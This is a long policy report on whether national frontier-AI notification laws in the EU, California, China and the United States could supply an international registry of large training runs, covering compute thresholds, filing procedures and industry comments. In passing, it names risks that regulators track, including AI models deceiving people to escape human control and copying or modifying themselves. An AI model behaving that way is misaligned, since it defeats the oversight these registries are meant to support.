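# Could National Frontier-AI Notification Laws Feed an International Registry?

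## What notification duties are and what an international registry would need from them

A frontier-AI notification law requires developers of very powerful AI models to tell a public authority that a model exists or soon will. A US executive order imposed such a duty from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act imposes one now, and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires developers to publish and file documents about their largest models. Each law has its own test for which models it covers and its own office that receives filings. An international registry would be a record, shared by several countries, of such models or of the computing jobs that produce them. If national filings already contained the necessary information, countries could build the registry without creating a new reporting duty.

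### Training and how to measure it

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions on data, usually text cut into short pieces called tokens. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and for the largest models it uses tens of thousands of chips for months. The main run, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Developers then refine the model with smaller amounts of training, such as fine-tuning.

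Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The laws count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. One such chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, the figure in the EU's law.

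For language models there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the parameters should change. The European Commission's guidelines use the same relation, describing compute as "typically proportional" to parameters multiplied by training examples (quoted in Sayssa, 2025, *Training compute*). In their worked example, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula.

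Meta's Llama 3.1-405B illustrates the estimate at a scale near the laws' thresholds. The model has 405 billion parameters, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) puts its training data at about 16 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 16 trillion, or about 3.9 × 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI calculates 3.8 × 10^25 from the same two quantities. Both figures are well over a threshold of 10^25 and well under one of 10^26.

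A developer can also calculate compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips came to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Why compute triggers the duty

A notification law has to pick out models before anyone knows what they can do. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or release, but they can work out its training compute beforehand from the planned size and the amount of data, and they need to do so to book the chips. The AI Act's preamble relies on this point. According to *Recital 112* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research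 Centre, therefore suggests that the duty to notify should arise when a developer commits resources to pre-training.

The compute used in a training run also indicates how much the run cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups.

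The figure is also attractive because outsiders can, in principle, check it. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Erben and colleagues list further possibilities: comparing the hardware count with the parameter-based estimate, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large clusters of chips for undeclared runs. These are mostly proposals. Without the developer's figures, outsiders estimate compute rather poorly. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Where developers had disclosed too little, it inferred compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese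 model, was more than four times too high. If a registry relied on public information alone, many of its entries would be guesses.

Compute is a crude measure of danger. It predicts a model's error rate fairly well, but the error rate predicts practical abilities less well, and risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a critic of thresholds, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

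One reason is that training methods improve. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, a result that once took 10^26 operations needs about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later. Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler report that such enhancements can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the compute count. A model can also gain ability from extra compute during use, by reasoning at length or trying a problem many times. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questions whether the EU's cutoff captures the source of ability in such reasoning models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a system that relies on extra compute during use might need only 10^24 training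 operations where another design needs 10^26. It would then stay below the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and requires notification.

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast a median of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. Its median forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP were 24 and 81. Epoch AI points out that regulators must either cope with the growing number of models or raise the threshold.

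These objections weigh heavily against a law that would use a compute threshold alone to decide which safety measures a company must take. They matter less for notification, which requires much less of a company. Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should be paired with light, provisional requirements, and they would use compute as an "initial filter" to help regulators decide where to look. Ansari also keeps compute as a first screen but denies that it is sufficient. A crude filter is adequate for a registry, provided that no government takes a model's absence from the list as evidence that the model is harmless.

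### Four kinds of duty

Laws on frontier models ask developers for four different things, which are not equally useful to a registry.

Advance notification means telling an authority that a covered model or training run exists or is planned. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider must notify within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it, and must include supporting evidence. The 2023 US executive order covered planned as well as ongoing training. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on that quarter's activities and their plans for the next six months.

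Publication at release, which SB 53 requires, means that the developer posts a public document when it makes a model available to customers. Anyone may copy that document into a registry, so confidentiality is not an obstacle. But the document appears after training has ended, and a company may never publish one for a model it keeps for its own use.

Periodic risk reports describe how a company assesses and limits the dangers of its models. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice, for instance, give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to their safety framework. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), they must do so within five business days of confirming the framework or any update to it. One framework can cover many models, so it is weak evidence that a particular training run took place.

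Incident reports are filed after something has gone wrong, and the AI Act requires them for serious incidents. They are most useful when a registry already has an entry for the model, because officials can then attach the report to it.

Advance notification is therefore the only one of the four that could supply data for a register of training runs still under way, though publication could supply data for a register of released models.

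### The registry proposals

McKernon and colleagues propose that each country set up its own registry, like those governments already keep for medicines, chemicals and nuclear material. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens, or if it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when running. For models relevant to certain dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the threshold would be 10^23 operations. Developers would register a model before making it available to the public and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. They reject quarterly updates as a constant burden that would add little. Registration would not be a licence. To enforce registration, governments would forbid businesses to use models that should be registered but are not, and would fine developers who fail to register.

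The paper proposes national registries because enforcement needs the powers of a state, but it also calls for the registries to be compatible. One country could accept a registration made in another, and several countries might eventually adopt a single registry.

For international purposes, the weak point is that registration happens just before release. This timing makes entries more accurate and spares developers from registering experiments that never lead to a release. But it also leaves the authorities uninformed during training and internal testing, when someone could steal the model or its developer could lose control of it. McKernon and colleagues concede this and say that governments should look at models earlier in the long term.

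*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sorts companies' duties into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing their security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. It proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise these domestic regimes and monitor compliance with common standards. The agency would grow in stages out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which would begin by sharing simple facts, such as the date a company intends to start training. Later, when a company released a model, monitors would check whether it had notified the right government. Companies also have reason to want a common format, since they would rather not supply "slightly different information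 in a dozen different ways". The incentive for states would be access to advanced chips.

Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and admits that the case weakens if progress stops depending on ever larger training runs by a few companies. The plan also requires countries to harmonise their domestic regimes. The American duty was in force when Belfield wrote in September 2024, but no longer in force four months later.

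Other schemes would need data on more models than national laws cover. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, generally lower than those in national legislation. National filings could not fill a registry with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, because developers would not have had to file for most of the models in it.

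### The minimum record

At a minimum, a registry must let a government match a model it can see to a training run that a developer has reported. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes hardware to verify developers' claims, argues that if every public model corresponds to a verified run, states can infer that a large undeclared run is unlikely. A model that is never released would escape this check. Matching a model to a run requires five facts.

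| Field | Minimum content | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developer's legal name and a contact | Finding the responsible company |
| Which model | A name or number that stays the same in every filing | Recognising two filings about one model |
| How much compute | A figure in FLOP and the method of counting | Seeing which thresholds the model crosses |
| When | Start of training, end of training, release | Telling a planned run from a finished model |
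| Where | Country of training and any cloud provider | Knowing which government can check the claim |

Most of these items come from McKernon and colleagues' list for national registries. The start of training comes from Belfield's notices, and the country of training is added here because several states sharing a record would need it. Deciding what counts as one model can be difficult. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. McKernon and colleagues would let developers register a family, with a full new entry only when a version exceeds the previous best by some margin, such as 20%.

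They would accept a compute figure within 10% of an independent assessment. That is precise enough to rank models but not to decide whether a model close to a threshold is over it, and laws also differ in which operations they count. They advise limiting the information collected about location, because a list of data centres could guide saboteurs and spies. They would ask for the total capacity of the clusters and the name of any cloud provider, but not detailed hardware information. Their national registry would also hold descriptions of a model's architecture, security and test results. An international registry can omit these at first, since they are among the most sensitive items and are not needed for matching.

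### Five tests for a national filing

Whether a national filing can supply this record depends first on the trigger, which is the threshold or other condition that brings a model under the law. If the median forecasts for the end of 2026 are right, about fifty models will fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a country with a 10^26 threshold would have no filings to contribute for any of them.

It matters who receives a notification because someone has to forward the facts to the registry. A central authority that handles frontier models can do this more easily than an emergency office can. If a company publishes the facts on its own website instead, the registry's staff would have to collect them.

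When a law requires notification determines whether a registry entry describes a plan, a training run in progress or a product already on sale. Two countries could each follow their own law and still report the same model a year apart.

Format covers which fields a developer must fill in and how it must express them. A compute figure in FLOP can go directly into a common record. A statement that the model exceeds a threshold gives only a lower bound, and a long safety report may contain no compute figure.

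The remaining test is whether the authority that holds a filing may lawfully share it with a foreign government or an international body.

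## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings, 2022 to 2026

China runs the oldest filing system still in operation. Since March 2022, companies have filed details of certain online services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, or with its provincial offices. The Chinese term for such a filing, *bei'an*, means roughly "putting on record". Companies must file if a service offered to the public could influence opinion, regardless of how much computing went into the model behind it.

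### Three sets of rules

The first rules cover recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or search results a user sees. Article 24, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that could sway what many people think or move them to act together. The provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, giving its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public.

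If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The provider must then show the number on its website or app, with a link to the published information. It must report changes within ten working days and the end of a service within 20. A provider that refuses to correct a breach faces a temporary suspension of updates to its service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is small for a large company. The online filing system opened on the day the rules took effect. Ordinary users can look up entries in it, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

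The second set, in force since 10 January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Article 19 in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) extends the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. App stores must check whether a service has filed and act against services that break the rules, for instance by removing them.

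Interim measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023. Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), uses the same test of influence on opinion and refers companies back to the 2022 filing procedure. Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The measures also cover services offered through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model.

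### How a generative AI filing works in practice

The CAC has added a second, much more demanding procedure for generative AI to the simple post-launch registration that the written rules suggest. The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers, who sometimes contradicted one another, spoke of a "dual registration system". *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes two filings, one with the central CAC for the algorithm and one with the provincial office for the generative AI service.

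A company usually begins with the algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. For a public-facing product, it then prepares the second filing. The attachments include a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also gives the authorities accounts for testing the model before launch. If the authorities are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. In Beijing the average filing now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

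Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews support Sheehan's view for public-facing products, because officials test those products and can keep them offline. The two views are easier to reconcile for simpler products, because an application that only calls a model already on file goes through a lighter registration with the local office.

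The procedure affects what an international registry could learn, and when. A generative AI service normally enters the official list around its launch, after training has ended. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot see which models are pending or have been sent back for changes. Officials know more than they publish, but the 2022 and 2023 rules require them to keep commercial secrets confidential, and China separately restricts sending data abroad.

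### The security assessment

All three sets of rules also require a security assessment. For generative AI, the company or an outside agency assesses the service against a technical standard. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued the first version in February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and appears in English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). According to the standard's introduction, it supports filing and registration, among other work.

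The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Another twelve cover commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information. The company writes banks of test questions, which it should update at least monthly, and draws random samples from them.

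| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third test guards against models that refuse everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

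A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. People then check at least 4,000 items from the full training data, and 96% of those items must be acceptable. Under the 2024 document, the company submitted the assessment report with its filing, and at least three responsible people, including the firm's legal representative, signed the report.

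These requirements are detailed, and a regulator learns a good deal from the reports about how a company controls its product. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and rapid releases in the Chinese industry. The larger difficulty for an international registry is that the 31 risks do not include a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or escape human control.

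### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that use models already on file. These are the newest official totals, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They include 133 services and 224 applications added in September and October.

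The official count of generative AI services in China rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. Companies added 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies added another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Beijing had 325 services by late October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or about a quarter of the national total.

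Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) names DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services on the list. But most entries cannot be frontier models, because the median forecast cited earlier was for 77 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by the end of 2026, and China's list is already sixteen times as long.

One model can also have several entries. Bit Wise found two filings for Baidu's Ernie, one as the service provider of a consumer app and one as the technical supporter of products for business customers. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) carried a November 2026 headline reporting that Apple had completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops. The headline mentioned no new training run. Staff at an international registry would therefore have to work out which entries share a model before they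 could count models.

Chinese rules require a live application to display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, so officials can trace a product in use to a filed service. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 public records from several lists to describe the country's AI industry.

### What the trigger leaves out

The filing duty applies to public services, so a company can complete a training run of any size without filing. Article 2 of the interim measures exempts a company that uses its model only for its own research or offers it only to customers abroad. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home. In May 2024, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of which had completed the filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never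 have planned a public release.

Neither the 2022 list of required information nor Bit Wise's list of attachments mentions training compute. Both lists are open-ended, and the interim measures let inspectors ask for explanations of a model's training data and algorithms, so the CAC may hold compute figures for some models. But China has published no size threshold above which a company must report a planned training run.

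Chinese regulators use numerical thresholds based on user numbers. Draft rules on AI that imitates human companions would require a security assessment once a service passed one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) records that the final measures took effect in July 2026. Such a threshold suits a regulator worried about influence on the public. It would cover a small model with a large audience but miss a very capable one that only its developer uses.

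Foreign models are mostly absent too. According to JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026*, only a China-based entity can submit an algorithm filing, and strict rules on content and data storage lead many foreign companies to prefer partnerships or business customers. This is a minor gap for an international registry, since other governments could supply entries for their own developers. The absence of China's internal models is more serious because no other government receives filings about them.

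### Frontier risk in newer laws and proposals

Chinese policy documents have begun to discuss the dangers that Western frontier-AI laws address. The 2024 standard told companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and for models that could help to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these dangers. The requirements chapters of the 2025 standard omit the passage. Yet in September 2025 the committee behind both standards added loss of control to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The committee recognises the risk, but its filing standard does not require companies to test for it.

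Legislation has moved slowly. In October 2025, China's legislature added a provision on AI safety and development to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) reports. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes the provision as a legal basis for later rules that imposes no detailed duties itself. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft. Meanwhile, scholars have drafted model laws. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes special obligations for foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and licences for high-risk activities. Law scholars at Nanjing University released another in April 2026, the third from an academic group, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

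Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirms that China still had no dedicated national AI law as of 4 November 2026. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, had promised to speed up legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that Wang also said developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and called on countries to coordinate how they handle them. A standard that covered training could close the gap left by the present trigger, but it will be unclear whether the standard requires training runs to be reported until a draft appears.

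### Content control or administrative capacity

Many specialists see the system as a way to control what people read and say, and its history supports that view. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the recommendation rules to official alarm at Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for readers and so weakened the Communist Party's control of the news. The deep-synthesis rules grew out of concern about face-swapping videos. Zou and Zhang likewise find that the generative AI measures deal particularly with the safety of information content. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected content to be the main concern when officials test a model, and the 31 risks fit that expectation.

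Other writers focus more on how the filing system could be used than on its present purpose. The CAC has a legal mandate, provincial offices, a numbering system and access to public-facing models before their release. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that regulators who already enforce demanding content rules could also enforce rules on catastrophic risk. Compliance Week predicts that Beijing will extend its existing filing system when a Chinese model raises the kind of alarm that Anthropic's Mythos did in the United States.

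Both readings can be right, since the same offices could process a different form. But to cover frontier risk, the CAC would also need a trigger that applies during training and testers who can judge whether a model is able to attack a computer network. That takes a different skill from judging whether a model answers political questions acceptably. The CAC's capacity may also be stretched. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that it was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering full review for high-risk models only. The list held about 190 models then and is now more than six times as long.

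## US reporting under the Defense Production Act, October 2023 to January 2025

The US reporting duty, unlike China's, applied to training, whether or not the developer planned to offer a product to the public. President Biden ordered it on 30 October 2023 in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from AI companies. Over the next 15 months the department ran one compulsory survey and proposed two ongoing reporting systems, one for developers and one for cloud companies. It had completed neither system when President Trump revoked the order.

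### Section 4.2 of the order

The order appears in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. Its reporting duty concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with at least tens of billions of parameters that learn from broad data, work across many fields and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and deceiving people to escape human control. A model also counted if a developer could easily modify it to do these things, and models counted even if their developers had added safeguards.

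Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intent to do so, had to keep the government informed on three subjects:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done in response

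Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster here means a group of machines linked closely enough to train one model together.

The order told the Commerce Department to set technical thresholds, and supplied temporary ones, because a definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before training. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A computing cluster qualified if it was in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

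These thresholds covered very different kinds of developer. At the rental prices cited earlier, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, a thousandth of the price of a 10^26 run, so a university laboratory could have crossed the biological threshold. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations a second, which would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, could reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at full speed. Real training takes longer because chips do not sustain their maximum speed.

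### The power to demand information

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the President to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. This power expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly to include homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

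An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that the government had mainly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, each leading to a written assessment. BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

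BIS had to connect frontier models to defence production, and did so in the notice for its 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software would need these models to remain competitive, so the government had to know how many companies could build them, whether the models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS also wanted to know about the models' dangerous abilities so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who used such models.

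### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to answer. The notice does not name them. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024) calls this a "pilot survey".

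Some of the questions can be inferred from later comments by SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies. SIIA asked BIS to revise its questions about general performance benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also wanted companies to be able to explain their answers about outside evaluators, who usually advise developers rather than decide whether a model is fit for release. It objected to the emphasis on a "pause" in development or deployment and preferred questions about whether the right safeguards were in place. The survey thus seems to have covered much more than whether a training run existed.

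### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposal to replace the single survey with regular reporting. A company would have had to email the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Companies acquiring or developing a large cluster would also have had to report. The deadlines were 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, so an April notice would have covered plans up to mid-October.

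The proposal raised the order's temporary threshold for cluster connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained on biological sequences to a separate survey. It kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations and added a note on how to count them.

After receiving a notice, BIS would have sent the company questions, which it would have had 30 calendar days to answer. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could have repeated the demand until it was satisfied. If BIS asked the company to clarify an answer, the company would have had seven days to respond, though it could have asked for more time. Companies that had answered the January survey in full would have needed to report only changes.

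After filing once, a company with no further activity to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. It could then have stopped filing until it had new activity to report. These confirmations would have helped anyone keeping a register, because for almost two years officials could have distinguished a company that had stopped large-scale training from one that had forgotten to file.

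Quarterly notices left gaps, however. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run in May would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July, and BIS might not have received answers to its questions until mid-August, by which time the run could have finished. The AI policy think tank IAPS therefore recommended, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, that BIS be able to request reports between the quarterly dates.

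#### Who would have had to report

The duty applied to a "covered U.S. person", meaning any US citizen or lawful permanent resident, any individual located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. An American company therefore could not have avoided reporting by training a model at a branch abroad. Subsidiaries incorporated in other countries and foreign companies that rent American chips seem to fall outside the definition. Universities and research centres were covered on the same terms as businesses.

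BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It noted that developers had trained all or virtually all existing models with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS would thus have received very few filings at first and more as training runs grew. The median forecast cited earlier was 24 models worldwide above the 10^26 threshold by the end of 2026.

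#### The questions BIS left open

The rule's text listed four topics for BIS's questions. Three came from the order: training activities, model weights and red-team results. The fourth was other information on the models' safety and reliability, or on activities and risks that raised national security concerns. BIS wrote that its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" these topics, and that it would specify the form of the answers in instructions sent after each notice.

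BIS therefore did not fix the questionnaire in the rule, which would have let it change the questions as models changed without a new round of rulemaking. But companies and foreign governments could not tell from the rule which facts a filing would contain. The four topics did not include the location and capacity of clusters, which companies had to report under the order, although BIS could have asked about both. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wanted BIS to develop the standard questionnaire through an open consultation and to consult again before revising it.

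### Reports from cloud providers

A different part of section 4.2 covered foreign developers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency, in this case one concerning cyberattacks. BIS published the proposal on 29 January 2024, three days after sending its survey.

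The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would have required a provider to report any transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS left the technical threshold to later interpretive rules. The order's temporary test covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above.

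The provider had 15 days to report after the transaction or learning of it. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have waited until it was certain. An investor that gave a foreign start-up computing credits might have had to report if it had reason to believe the start-up would use them for a covered model. A project that began below the threshold could also become reportable when its plans changed. American providers had to impose the same duty on foreign companies that resold their services, and to stop supplying any reseller that persistently failed to comply.

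Here BIS did specify the fields for each report, covering the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, the security measures for the model's weights, and any serious security breach in the previous four years. Each report also had to identify the customer by name, address, owners, means of payment and internet addresses. The table compares both proposals with the minimum record for an international registry.

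| Field | Developer's notice to BIS | Cloud provider's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The company sending the notice | The foreign customer and its owners |
| Which model | Not specified | Not specified |
| How much compute | More than 10^26 operations | An estimated number of operations |
| When | Under way or planned within six months | Expected start and end dates |
| Where | Not specified | The provider, and where the request came from |

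BIS could have asked developers for the missing facts after receiving a notice, but the rule did not guarantee that it would. The cloud proposal came closer to producing a usable registry entry, although it did not require the model's name and covered only foreign customers. It also required far more personal and financial information than a registry would need.

The cloud proposal drew 522 comments, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The technology trade group NetChoice (2024) warned that reporting on large models would have a chilling effect and rejected the idea of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported identity checks on cloud customers but urged BIS to delay the provisions on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt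 complementary rules. Similar rules in allied countries would also have been useful for a registry, because each country's cloud companies could have reported training runs that the developer's home government might not see.

### Comments on the developer rule

Industry groups focused on the burden of the proposed developer rule. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all respondents together. SIIA and CCIA divided this by 15 companies to get about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time, and called the figure far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and agreed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), explaining that companies would have to coordinate engineers, testers, lawyers and the business teams that forecast demand for computing. Dividing by 15 is not quite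 fair to BIS, because 15 was the top of its range. With five respondents, the same total would have allowed 1,000 hours each.

The Chamber asked for annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted them once or twice a year. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer questions and to be able to file a short confirmation for clusters they had already reported. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to respond. Less frequent reports would have been easier to prepare, but an annual notice covering only the next six months would have left many runs unreported until they were over.

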